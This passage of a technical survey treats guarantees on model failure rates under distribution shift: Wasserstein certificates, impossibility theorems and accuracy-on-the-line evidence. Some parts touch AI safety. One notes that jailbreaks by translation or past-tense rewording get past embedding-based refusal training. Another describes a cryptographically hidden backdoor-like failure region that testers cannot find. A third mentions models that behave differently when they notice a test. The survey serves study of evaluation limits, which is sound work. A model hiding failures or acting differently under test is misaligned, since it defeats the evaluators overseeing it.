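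Accuracy figures also give a lower bound on the distance between two populations. Reversing the two-coin argument shows that if a model's error rises from 18.3% to 28.6%, the largest density ratio is at least 1.56, chi-squared is at least 0.071 and KL is at least 0.031. A set with a smaller radius excludes Puerto Rico. The true divergences may be far larger, since they equal these minimums only if the shift changes nothing but how often the model errs.

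Liu and colleagues measured accuracy, not whether each target fell inside the sets used in training. The robust methods did well in three of the seven settings and poorly in the others, and their results depended heavily on their hyperparameters. One possible reason they give is that the uncertainty set contains no information about the target. Choosing the hyperparameters using labelled data from the target notably improved both the robust methods and tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees. The comparison is weakened because the robust methods used neural networks, while most of the other specialised methods used tree ensembles, which tend to be strong on tabular data.

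An August 2025 revision expanded the study to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. The robust methods performed no better than ordinary ones. Model type and tuning affected performance more than the choice of uncertainty set or its radius. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) also describes robust optimisation as ineffective against real shifts in tabular data, but it cites earlier work for this claim, so it is not independent evidence.

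These results concern training, and a training method can perform poorly without making a worst-case limit false. They matter for certificates because, if most real shifts change the correct answer for a given input, a radius estimated from unlabelled inputs can be far too small. Liu and colleagues expect such changes to be less common in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what is needed to determine the answer. They did not test this, since their data came only from economics and transport.

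## Wasserstein uncertainty sets and inputs never tested

Of the uncertainty sets covered so far, only the total variation set includes inputs that P cannot produce. Its guarantee assumes the model could fail on all of them, even one that differs by only a comma from an input the model passed. Wasserstein sets also include untested inputs, but they account for how far each one is from the tested inputs.

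### The cost of moving probability

The Wasserstein distance starts from a distance c(x, x′) between single inputs, which the user chooses. A transport plan π states how much probability to move from each input x to each input x′ so that P turns into Q. The cost of a plan is the average distance moved, and the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W(P, Q) = min over π of E_π[ c(x, x′) ]

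Suppose P always produces the input 0 and Q always produces the input 0.001. The only plan moves everything by 0.001, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.001. But P and Q have no input in common, so total variation is 1 and KL is infinite. If Q always produced the input 1,000 instead, the Wasserstein distance would rise to 1,000 and the other two would stay the same. If any two different inputs are at distance 1, only the amount of probability moved matters, so the Wasserstein distance equals total variation.

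Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, used transport costs because KL can be infinite between two models that produce almost the same samples. In an example from Gao and Kleywegt (2016), *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, a poor camera records a photograph with too little contrast, which pushes all the grey levels towards the middle of the scale from 0 to 255. The KL divergence from the recorded grey levels is 5.05 for the true photograph and only 2.33 for a version too dark to show much detail, so any KL set around the recorded levels that contains the truth also contains the dark version. The Wasserstein distances are 30.7 grey levels for the true photograph and 84.0 for the dark one, so the true photograph is closer, as a viewer would expect.

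### An adversary with a travel budget

The Wasserstein uncertainty set contains every Q with W(P, Q) ≤ ρ. Both papers prove that, for a very wide class of losses, the worst risk in the set is

R_ρ(f) = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + E_P[ max over x′ of ( ℓ(x′) − λ c(x, x′) ) ] },

where ℓ(x) is the model's loss on input x.

The formula describes an adversary who may move every tested input but must keep the average distance moved within ρ. The multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of distance. The adversary moves each input to the point where the loss minus the distance penalty is highest, which may be where the input already is. Gao and Kleywegt show that if a worst case exists for a sample of n tested inputs, there is one that sends each input to a single point, except that one input's probability may be split between two points.

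As with the dual formula for f-divergences, any λ gives an upper bound. By the definition of the maximum, ℓ(x′) is at most λc(x, x′) plus the term in the expectation, for every pair of inputs and every λ. Averaging this inequality over a transport plan of cost at most ρ shows that R_Q(f) is at most the expression in braces.

The rules for the adversary must also specify whether it can change correct answers. For adversarial training, Birrell and Shen assign an infinite cost to any move that does, so an input keeps its correct answer when it moves. The uncertainty set therefore excludes concept shift, such as the content filter's reversed labels, at every radius.

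### The distance to the nearest failure

For a pass/fail loss, let r(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input on which the model fails. Blanchet and Murthy show that the formula becomes

R_ρ(f) = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + E_P[ max(1 − λ r(x), 0) ] }.

Suppose every input under P lies at least 0.5 from any failure, and the radius is 0.01. With λ = 2 the expectation is zero and the bound is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, so the failure rate under any Q in the set is at most 2%. The adversary must move an input at least 0.5 to turn it into a failure, so if it can move inputs by at most 0.01 on average, it can turn at most 2% of them into failures.

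If inputs lie at different distances from a failure, the adversary moves the nearest ones first. Suppose 1% of inputs lie 0.1 from a failure, 9% lie 0.3 away and the rest lie much further away. Moving the nearest 1% uses 0.001 of the 0.01 radius. The remaining 0.009 is enough to move another 3% of inputs by 0.3 each, so the worst failure rate is 4%.

This combines easily with a test that finds no failures. Suppose a developer draws 3,000 inputs from P and proves for each that no failure lies within 0.5 of it. By the same calculation as for 3,000 passes, at most 0.1% of inputs under P lie within 0.5 of a failure, with 95% confidence. In the worst case, all of those inputs become failures without using any of the adversary's transport budget. Each remaining input must move at least 0.5 to reach a failure, so a budget of 0.01 can turn at most 2% of inputs into failures. The failure rate is therefore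 at most 0.021 for every Q within 0.01 of P. Unlike a certificate from a reweighting set, this one covers inputs that P could never produce.

The bound depends on how far real use moves relative to how far away the failures are. The unit of distance doesn't matter, because doubling every distance doubles both the radius and the distance to failure. In the Welsh launch, suppose every Welsh prompt is at distance D from every other prompt. Then W(P, Q) is 0.0499 × D, and the bound gives 0.0001 + 0.0499 = 0.05, the true failure rate, whatever D is.

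Passed tests don't establish the distance of 0.5, because a pass at x shows only that x itself isn't a failure. If the developer also tries 3,000 random variations within 0.5 of x and all pass, this limits the share of failing variations to about 0.1%, but an adversary needs only one. Birrell and Shen describe inputs that an attacker modifies to cause misclassification as a well-known weakness of deep networks in particular. An attack that finds a failure at 0.2 proves that the distance is at most 0.2, but an unsuccessful attack doesn't prove that there are no failures within the range it searched.

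If every tested input had a failure within 0.01 of it, a Wasserstein radius of 0.01 would allow a failure rate of 100%. Proving that failures are farther away requires using the model itself. Suppose the model fails only if an internal score falls below 0.5, the score at x is 0.9, and it changes by at most 0.8 per unit of distance. Then the nearest failure is at least 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 away. But the limit of 0.8 must hold everywhere near x, and slopes measured at sampled points can underestimate the maximum.

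### Certificates for smooth losses

If a graded loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, then the risk under Q is at most R_P(f) + Lρ. Gao (2020) uses this bound in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* to connect robust training with penalties on steep losses. A pass/fail loss jumps from 0 to 1, so it has no finite L.

For a complicated model, the obstacle is the maximum over x′. Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026), in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization*, note that this maximum is generally hard to compute and replace it with a smooth average over random perturbations of each input. This helps with training, but at any given λ the smoothed value never exceeds the true maximum, so it isn't an upper bound on the worst case over the original set.

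Sinha and colleagues took another route in 2018, which Pham, Truong and colleagues (2025) restate in *Promoting Ensemble Diversity with Interactive Bayesian Distributional Robustness for Fine-tuning Foundation Models*. They fix the price λ instead of the radius and let the adversary travel any distance at that price. By the argument above, this one calculation bounds the risk at every distance:

R_Q(f) ≤ λ W(P, Q) + E_P[ max over x′ of ( ℓ(x′) − λ c(x, x′) ) ]

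If λ = 2 and the expectation is 0.03, the risk is at most 0.05 for a Q at distance 0.01 and at most 0.13 for one at distance 0.05.

The method works best with squared distance as the cost. If the slope of the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance, then for any λ above K/2 the quantity in brackets has a single peak, which a simple uphill search finds. For smaller λ there may be several peaks, and the search may stop at a low one. The certificate is then too low, just as the disagreement bounds were too low when the critic missed the largest disagreement. Few developers know K for a large network, so they can't easily tell whether λ is above K/2.

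### A radius for sampling error

So far the set has been centred on P, but a developer has only a sample from P. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, centre the set on the n sampled inputs and choose the radius so that the set contains P with a stated confidence. With the same confidence, the worst risk in the set is an upper limit on the risk under P. A KL set around the sample can't contain P if the inputs are continuous, because every distribution in it gives positive probability to each sampled input, and a continuous distribution gives any single input a probability of zero.

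The necessary radius shrinks very slowly as the number of tests, n, grows. Gao gives its order as n^(−1/d) for inputs with d > 2 coordinates. With 100 coordinates, halving the radius takes 2^100 (about 10^30) times as many tests.

A simple case shows the size of the problem. Let P be uniform over a cube with 100 coordinates, each between 0 and 1, and let the distance between two inputs be their largest difference in any coordinate. A sample of n inputs can cover only so much of the cube, which puts a lower limit on its Wasserstein distance from P, wherever the sampled inputs happen to fall:

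| Sampled inputs | Distance from P is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.495 |
| 3,000 | 0.457 |
| 1 million | 0.431 |
| 10^169 | 0.01 |

A million tests barely improve on a single test at the centre of the cube. An uncertainty set guaranteed to contain P would need a radius of at least 0.431, and if failures are 0.5 away, that radius allows a failure rate of 86%. Real data usually vary in fewer directions than they have coordinates, which reduces the problem but rarely removes it.

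Comparing two samples fails to measure a real shift here, much as it did for the L1 distance. In this example, the Wasserstein distance between 3,000 test inputs and 3,000 inputs from real use would be about 0.46 or more even if P and Q were identical.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a tutorial, calls the slow rate fundamental for a set that must contain P, but adds that containing P is sufficient for a guarantee, not necessary. The certificate of 0.021 above is an example of a guarantee that doesn't need the set to contain P. It uses the sample only to bound how often inputs drawn from P fall within 0.5 of a failure, and 3,000 tests are enough to estimate that single frequency in any number of dimensions.

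Gao proves a similar result for a whole class of models at once. With a radius of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, the worst risk in the set exceeds the true risk under P for every model in the class, apart from a remainder of order 1/n. For scale, 1/√n is about 0.018 for 3,000 inputs and 0.001 for a million. Earlier papers by Blanchet and colleagues had reached the 1/√n rate only in the limit of very large samples. Gao's theorem places conditions on P and requires a loss whose slope is limited or changes gradually, which excludes pass/fail losses. A set with such a small radius usually doesn't contain P, so it covers only sampling error, like the f-divergence sets whose radius shrinks with n.

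### A separate radius for real shift

A developer therefore needs one allowance for the sample and another for the shift. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, put both into one formula for the score threshold of conformal prediction. For a classifier, the score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. They measure shift by the largest distance that any probability has to move, instead of the average, and call the limit on it η. With enough Wasserstein allowance r for sampling error, the threshold is

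(90% quantile of the calibration scores) + r + η.

If the quantile is 0.80, r is 0.02 and η is 0.03, then the threshold is 0.85, and the set includes every answer the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

The formula for r requires a lower bound m on the density of the scores. For 3,000 scores and 95% confidence, r is 0.025/m, which is 0.25 if the density falls to 0.1 anywhere in the range. Developers usually don't know m, so they tune r by trial, but Long and colleagues point out that this loses the guarantee for P. Conformal prediction can provide that guarantee with a slightly higher quantile and no knowledge of m, and Long and colleagues recommend it as the default when there is no shift. The allowance η is the same in both methods.

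Long and colleagues calibrated the methods on 1,000 clean images for 90% coverage, then tested them on photographs with artificial noise, blur and fog at five levels of severity. As noise increased, the coverage of ordinary conformal sets fell from 87% to 50%. The corrected methods did better, but the researchers had set the allowances for one group of them to whatever gave 90% coverage at the mildest level. The most reliable method in that group that still gave usable sets kept its guarantee at the two mildest levels for all three kinds of corruption, but lost it as the corruption became more severe. One alternative, which also used a Wasserstein allowance for sampling error, returned all 1,000 possible labels in 34% of trials with mild blur.

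Scores have only one dimension, so this method avoids the slow rate. But η now limits how much the model's scores may change between P and Q. Computing a score requires the correct answer, so a tester needs labelled inputs from Q to measure η, as with the joint error λ in the adaptation bounds.

### Distances on text

Recent work applies Wasserstein sets to language models mainly in training, as in the robust preference training of Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025). Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, extend the idea to a method in which the model writes two replies to each prompt and learns to match the difference between their reward scores. Their Wasserstein version adds a penalty on the size of the loss gradient. They report better results than earlier robust and ordinary methods on mixtures of preferences not seen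 in training.

Their theorem bounds the error in the model's estimated parameters, not a failure rate. With d parameters and n examples, the squared error shrinks in proportion to d/n, up to logarithmic factors, if rewards are linear in known features and the data cover those features well. Their Wasserstein distance can use any pseudometric, a distance that may be zero between different items, so the theory doesn't specify when two prompts are close.

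Pham and colleagues avoid the question of untested inputs by applying the Wasserstein set to the model's weights, so the set contains no new prompts. They fine-tune LLaMA-2 on commonsense questions so that the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. This improved accuracy.

A certificate for untested prompts would need a distance between texts. Counting changed words is the simplest choice, but it tracks meaning poorly. "Delete the old files after the backup" and "Delete the old files before the backup" differ by one word, but only one is safe. Translating a prompt into Welsh changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning.

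Embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent text, seem more promising because similar words tend to have similar embeddings. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, examine training that perturbs the embeddings of harmful requests and teaches the model to refuse the perturbed versions too. They note that models trained this way can still comply when someone translates the request into another language or puts it in the past tense. Training on nearby embeddings didn't protect against these rewordings, even though they mean nearly the same thing as the original request.

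This evidence about distance is indirect, because it concerns which attacks succeed, not how far a translation lies from its original. There is also a structural reason to expect the problem, since perturbing a prompt's embeddings keeps the number of word pieces the same, while translation usually changes it. Most perturbed embeddings also correspond to no text. In their own training, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues set the radius to infinity and limited only the number of search steps, to have one less setting to tune. This is reasonable for training, but it leaves no finite ρ for a certificate.

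They address this by generating more varied prompts with a second language model. They prove that the robust risk on generated prompts differs from the risk on real ones by at most 2Mε, where M is the largest possible loss and ε is the average total variation distance between real and generated prompts that lead to a given harmful reply. The bound again depends on an unknown total variation distance, which nobody can estimate accurately from samples of text.

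A developer could instead define a distance that ignores language, so that a prompt and its translation are at distance zero. The radius would then be easier to justify, because the launch in Wales would hardly count as a shift. But every English prompt with a Welsh translation would be at distance zero from a failure, so the adversary could translate all of them into Welsh without using any of the radius. The certified limit on the failure rate would then be close to 100%, although the true rate in Wales is 5%.

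## Impossibility results for guarantees without assumptions

The guarantees described so far need assumptions that a test under P cannot check, and better proofs would not remove that need. Two situations can produce exactly the same test data but have very different failure rates under Q, so no method that relies only on those data can be right about both. Each impossibility theorem in this field constructs such a pair.

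*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) studies a learning algorithm that receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. The algorithm has to find a classifier that does nearly as well under Q as the best one in a class H. A small HΔH-divergence and a small joint error λ are enough together, by the bound that contains both. The theorems show that the covariate shift assumption cannot replace either of them.

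### Odd and even numbers

Let the inputs be the whole numbers from 0 to 1,999. P is uniform over the odd numbers, all correctly labeled 0, and Q is uniform over the even numbers, all correctly labeled 1. H contains the threshold classifiers, which output 1 below some value and 0 at or above it.

Covariate shift holds because no input occurs under both distributions, so none can have different correct answers under P and Q. As in the example of the 1,000 strips, the divergence is tiny because the probabilities of any run of consecutive numbers under P and Q differ by at most 0.001. H also contains a perfect classifier for each domain, but "always 0", which is perfect under P, is wrong on every input from Q.

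λ is large because every threshold's errors on the odd and even numbers add up to at least 0.999. The bound is therefore 0 + 0.001 + 0.999 = 1, which is exactly the target error of "always 0".

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues argue that the problem remains essentially the same when P and Q share their inputs, if P gives each input it was missing a very small probability. If P gives each even number a probability of one in a billion, the density ratio on those numbers is finite, about a million, but a sample of 3,000 labelled examples contains an even number only 0.3% of the time. Learning the labels of the even numbers would take millions of examples.

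### Two tasks with the same data

A second construction concerns reweighting. P is uniform between 0 and 1, and the correct answer under P is 1 except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. Q is uniform between 0.9 and 1. In the first task, the correct answers under Q are the same as under P, so they are all 1. In the second task, they are all 0.

Ordinary training picks the threshold 0.7 because that threshold errs only on the top tenth of the source inputs, while a threshold of 1 would err on the fifth between 0.7 and 0.9. Reweighting gives the examples above 0.9 weight 10 and all others weight 0. The remaining examples all have label 1, so training on them picks the threshold 1.

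| Method | Threshold | Target error, answers unchanged | Target error, answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.7 | 100% | 0% |
| Reweighting | 1 | 0% | 100% |

Half the divergence is 0.9 in both tasks, and λ is small in both, at 0.2 and 0.1. The labelled examples and the unlabelled inputs are also the same, so an algorithm has no information for choosing between the two methods.

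Assuming covariate shift would resolve this example by ruling out the second task, but only because P and Q share the inputs above 0.9. The proof of the first theorem removes that overlap.

### The two theorems

**Covariate shift and a small λ are not enough for a guarantee.** Suppose a fine grid replaces the inputs above 0.9. On this grid, P produces only odd points, all labeled 1, and Q produces only even points. The correct labels under Q could be all 1 or all 0. Covariate shift holds in both cases because P never produces an even grid point. In both cases λ is at most 0.2, and narrower strips make it arbitrarily small.

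Any classifier the algorithm returns labels each even grid point correctly under one candidate and incorrectly under the other, so its two target errors add up to 1 and at least one of them is 0.5 or more. This holds for every possible set of samples, and the samples have the same distribution under both candidates. So for at least one candidate, the algorithm's target error is at least 0.5 with probability at least one half, however large the samples are.

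**Covariate shift and a small divergence are not enough.** The example with odd and even numbers also shows this if the correct label for the even numbers can be either 1 or 0. The divergence is 0.002 in both cases, but λ is 0.999 in one and 0 in the other. The errors in the two cases again add up to 1, and the rest of the proof is the same.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues conclude that covariate shift is "in a sense irrelevant in this setting". The assumption cannot replace a small divergence or a small λ, and it adds nothing when both hold. This conclusion applies when the algorithm has no labels from Q and there is no assumed bound on the density ratio. If the ratio is known and bounded, covariate shift makes importance weighting correct.

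### A limited but unknown density ratio

Limiting the ratio without knowing it doesn't solve the learning problem. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, a set of lecture slides, gives the theorem. Covariate shift holds, no input is more than twice as likely under Q as under P, and a class of VC dimension 1 contains a perfect classifier for Q. To reach a target error of ε with probability 1 − δ, the learner still needs at least

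√( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) · N )

examples from P and Q combined, where N is the number of possible inputs. For strings of 100 bits and ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 10¹⁵ examples. If the learner had labelled examples from Q, a standard bound for a class of VC dimension 1 would ask for about 1,300.

The following example meets these conditions and shows where the difficulty comes from. Half of the N inputs have the correct answer "yes" and half "no", in no pattern. P is uniform over all inputs, while Q is uniform over either the "yes" half or the "no" half. The learner has to choose between "always yes" and "always no". The only useful evidence is an input that appears in both the labelled sample and the sample from Q, and the samples probably share no input until their size reaches about √N.

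This result limits learning more than certification. Both constant classifiers fail on half of the inputs from P, so a ratio of 2 allows a target error of 100%. With the same ratio, a model with an error of 0.001 under P would have an error of at most 0.002 under Q, and this bound requires no data from Q. Similarly, Ben-David notes that labelled examples from P are enough for learning if the learner knows a class of finite VC dimension that contains a perfect classifier for P.

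### Estimating the risk of a finished model

The argument from indistinguishable pairs also applies to a tester, who doesn't choose a classifier. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) compares a safe model with one that fails on a certain region of inputs and gives the same outputs as the safe model everywhere else. For example, a self-driving car's makers might test it on few snowy roads, and a customer might then drive it only in a snowy region.

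Let the region have probability p under P and q under Q. The tester draws n inputs at random from P, runs the model and reports an estimate of its risk under Q. If the unsafe model always fails in the region and neither fails elsewhere, then for any way of forming the estimate, its average error for at least one of the two models is at least

(q/4) · (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.0001, q = 0.5 and n = 1,000 tests, this is 0.125 × 0.905 ≈ 0.113. A simplified version of the theorem, which holds when np is at most 1/6, gives 5q/24, or about 0.104.

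The two models have true risks of 0 and 0.5. A test of 1,000 inputs misses the region about 90.5% of the time, and the two models then produce identical records. Any number the tester reports in that case has an average error of at least 0.25 across the two models, because its distances from 0 and 0.5 add up to at least 0.5. Multiplying by 0.905 gives a lower bound of 0.226 on the average error, which is twice the theorem's figure because one step of Srivastava's proof loses a factor of two. Always reporting 0.25, without running any tests, does almost as well as any method can.

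The result depends on the density ratio in the region, which is 0.5/0.0001 = 5,000. If the developer can state that no ratio exceeds 10, then q is at most 10p, and the theorem's lower bound on the average error is at most about 0.0009 with 1,000 tests. This is ordinary sampling error, which more tests reduce in proportion to 1/n.

Testers may also choose inputs instead of drawing them at random. Srivastava's bound for that case is much weaker, (p/4)(1 − np), or about 0.00002 with the same numbers. The proof scatters the failing region at random over all inputs, so no strategy can reliably find it. But such a region also has probability p under Q, on average, so it cannot be rare in testing and common in use.

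To get both, Srivastava uses cryptography. Each input is a pair of strings, and the model fails if a certain function maps the second string to the first. The function is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret key. Random pairs practically never make the model fail, but someone with the key can build a failing pair for any first string, so every input in use could make the model fail. A tester with realistic computing power cannot find such a pair. This assumes that such functions exist, which is standard but unproved, and that the tester cannot compute the function.

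Srivastava also considers a tester who inspects the model's internal state with a probe that detects the hidden condition. If the probe is right 90% of the time, both when the condition holds and when it doesn't, about 62,000 samples each from P and Q are supposed to be enough to estimate the risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. This requires samples from Q, and the count looks too low for rare regions. At p = 0.0001, only about six of the 62,000 tests would fall in the region, too few to estimate the loss there.

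### A circuit that fails on one hidden interval

Some claims about a model concern every input, for instance that it adds any two numbers correctly. Wu and colleagues, who designed the shared test for many environments, also prove a theorem about such claims. Their models are Boolean circuits, networks of simple logic gates that read a string of n bits and output 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The tester wants to estimate how many of the 2ⁿ inputs fail, to within M. The tester may choose each input in the light of earlier results and may make T tests. If

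T · (2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻²,

no procedure succeeds with probability of at least 2/3 on every circuit.

In the proof, a fair coin flip determines the circuit. On heads, the circuit never fails. On tails, it fails on 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, starting at a random place. The T tests together hit that interval with probability at most 1/4, so with probability at least 3/4 they find no failures whichever way the coin lands. The tester must then estimate the number of failing inputs without knowing which circuit it has. An estimate of M or less is off by more than M for the failing circuit, and a larger estimate is off by more than M for the perfect one. The procedure therefore errs with probability at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, which is more than 1/3.

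Limiting the model's complexity doesn't help much here, because the failing circuit is simple. It only has to check whether the input lies between two fixed numbers, which takes a number of gates proportional to n. The tester can run many more tests than the circuit has gates and still miss the interval.

For strings of 100 bits and a million tests, the hidden interval can contain about 3 × 10²³ inputs, which is only one input in four million. A million clean tests on uniformly random strings certify a failure rate below about three in a million under that same distribution. The failing circuit's rate is below this bound, so the theorem doesn't contradict ordinary random testing. The bound no longer holds if the strings in use come mostly from the interval.

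### The argument in three premises

These results share one argument:

1. A tester runs a finite number of tests.
2. Use may concentrate on inputs that the tests did not include.
3. On those inputs the model may do anything, whatever it did in the tests.

For any clean test record, the third premise implies that some model has the same record and fails on every other input. The second implies that some Q consists entirely of those other inputs. The model's failure rate under that Q is 100%, so the record alone supports no limit below 100%. The learning theorems instead allow the correct answers to be anything on inputs outside the sample, with the same effect.

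The first premise fails only for small systems. A controller with 20 on/off switches has about a million settings, and a tester can try them all. If the controller always responds to a setting the same way and the correct responses don't change, the results cover every possible Q. A chatbot has far too many possible prompts to test them all.

The bounded-shift assumption rules out the second premise. For example, a cap on the density ratio prevents Q from concentrating on inputs that were rare under P. Other approaches don't restrict Q, but instead assume limits on how a model can behave on untested inputs.

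### Limits on untested behaviour

**Smoothness.** If similar inputs usually have the same correct answer, a tested input carries information about its neighbours. Ben-David's slides give a guarantee for the simplest learner that uses this, which labels each new input like the nearest labelled example. The inputs are points in a cube with d coordinates between 0 and 1, covariate shift holds, and no region is more than M times as likely under Q as under P. With n labelled examples from P, the average target error is at most

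2 · (lowest possible target error) + φ(L) + 4LM√d · n^(−1/(d+1)),

where φ(L) limits the probability of an input near which the answer changes more steeply than L per unit of distance. This excludes the odd and even numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1 their labels flip between neighbours 1/2,000 apart, so L would have to be about 2,000.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of coordinates grows. With L = 1 and M = 1, which means no shift, getting the last term below 0.1 takes about 181,000 examples for two coordinates and about 10²⁶³ for 100. For a finished model, the corresponding assumption is a proved distance from each tested input to the nearest failure, as in the Wasserstein certificates.

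Wu and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't apply to every class of models, and they give parity functions as an example. A parity function selects some positions in a string of bits and outputs 1 if the number of ones there is odd. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings, so the errors of a wrong one cannot be confined to a small interval. Its probability of passing tests on 20 random strings is about one in a million. For strings of 100 bits, the 100 strings that contain a single 1 identify the function completely, so a parity function that is correct on all of them is correct under every Q.

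The added assumption is that the model belongs to the class. Tests can't establish this, because a circuit that computes the right parity everywhere except on one short interval would probably pass the same tests. Someone would have to prove membership from the model's construction, and nobody designs a language model so that any errors it makes must be common.

**The transfer exponent.** Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, assume a direct link between errors in the two domains. A classifier's excess error is the amount by which its error exceeds that of the best classifier in H. A number ρ is a transfer exponent from P to Q if, for some constant C and every classifier in H,

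(excess error under Q)^ρ ≤ C · (excess error under P).

Suppose C = 1 and a classifier has an excess error of 0.001 under P. Its excess error under Q is then at most 0.001 if ρ = 1, 0.032 if ρ = 2 and 0.1 if ρ = 3.

This condition can hold where other measures of distance fail. One of their examples uses linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, with P and Q uniform on two spheres of different sizes centered there. The spheres share no points, so the density ratio is infinite. But the labels depend only on the direction of the input, so every classifier has the same error under both distributions, and ρ and C are 1. In another example, P is uniform between 0 and 2, Q is uniform between 0 and 1, and the correct rule is a threshold at ½. The error under Q is never more than twice the error under P, whereas a divergence of the HΔH kind leaves a gap of ¼ however much data from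 P is available.

The exponent ρ also depends on the direction of transfer. If P has few inputs near the boundary between the two labels and Q has many, a classifier with a small error under P can have a larger one under Q, so ρ from P to Q is high. In the opposite direction it can be 1. In the simplest noise-free case with ρ = 2, a million labelled examples from P are roughly as useful as a thousand from Q.

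*Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (Kpotufe and Martinet, 2018) introduced an earlier form of the exponent, which measures how thin P is compared with Q around each input. It shows that the benefit of labels from Q for classification ranges from small to dramatic, depending on the exponent's value. *Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) proves that smoothness cannot make up for a bad value of a related exponent, however many bounded derivatives the unknown function has.

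Hanneke and Kpotufe mostly assume that the best classifier for P is also a best one for Q. Without this assumption, the error bound also includes that classifier's excess error under Q, which no method can avoid. The example with odd and even numbers violates the assumption as badly as possible. "Always 0" has no excess error under P and an excess error of 1 under Q, so no values of C and ρ satisfy the definition. Checking whether the best classifiers agree requires labels from Q.

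Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) argue in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that worst-case theorems give too much weight to hard problems that are rare. They replace the worst case with a probability distribution over combinations of P, Q and correct labels, and judge a learner by its average target error. The best possible average error is 0.5 if both labellings of the even numbers are equally likely, and 0.01 if the even numbers have the same label as the odd ones in 99 cases out of 100. They measure a problem's difficulty by how uncertain the labels under Q remain after the learner has processed all the data, and prove that this uncertainty sets a lower limit on any learner's error.

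The same reply applies to Srivastava, who acknowledges that the theorems concern worst-case models and don't imply that typical trained models contain hidden conditions. Suppose one model in 100 has the failing region described above. A tester who reports a risk of 0 after every clean record is off by about 0.0045 on average, but for a model that has the region, the report is usually off by 0.5. The one-in-100 figure is an added assumption that has to come from knowledge of how developers build models. It would be hard to justify if models behaved differently whenever they noticed a test.

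### Accuracy that carries over

The last reply is empirical. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many image models under natural shifts, including new versions of standard photograph collections, satellite pictures and wildlife photographs. Models that were more accurate under P were also more accurate under Q, and the correlation was strong. It held across model designs, training settings, amounts of data and lengths of training, and was more precise than domain adaptation theory would suggest. The paper also reports weaker correlations for some shifts, such as certain artificial image corruptions and tissue samples in a medical dataset.

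A developer could use such a pattern to predict a new model's accuracy under Q. If earlier models with accuracies of 90% and 95% under P scored 70% and 80% under Q, a straight line predicts 82% under Q for a new model that scores 96% under P. Language models show the same tendency. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) therefore statistically controls for accuracy under P before comparing results on different shifted test sets, since otherwise the comparison would mostly reflect that good models do well everywhere.

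Later work found exceptions to the pattern in real data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports cases where models that perform better under P perform worse under Q, so choosing models by their results under P misses the best ones for Q. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains how noisy data combined with nuisance features, which have no bearing on the correct answer, can be enough to turn the correlation negative. The paper also proves a lower bound on the error under Q for linear classifiers.

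An average over Q can also hide the reversal. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found coherent groups of examples in shifted test sets on which models with higher accuracy under P did worse. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another.

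A model can have higher average accuracy than another and still be worse for most patients. Suppose model A is 78% accurate on three quarters of the patients at the second hospital and 98% accurate on the rest, while model B is 80% and 70% accurate on the same two groups. Model A averages 83% and model B 77.5%, but model A is less accurate on the larger group. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes the positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy to the choice of test sets, which leave out the shifts that would make a model's shortcuts harmful.

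A forecast from the line assumes that the new model resembles the earlier ones and that the new shift resembles the shifts used to fit the line. These assumptions are weakest for a rare failure that no earlier model had. Fitting the line also requires labelled inputs from Q, as does measuring λ.

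## Abstaining, asking for help and limiting the policy

The impossibility proofs assume that a learner or tester must commit itself on every input from Q without seeing any correct answers from Q. Several guarantees relax one of these conditions by letting the system refuse an input, check a sample of real traffic first, learn the correct answer after each prediction, or ask a person. A designer can also restrict the system so that its behaviour stays close to something trusted. None of these guarantees assumes in advance that real inputs stay close to the tested ones, but each relies on some other assumption.

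### Refusing some inputs

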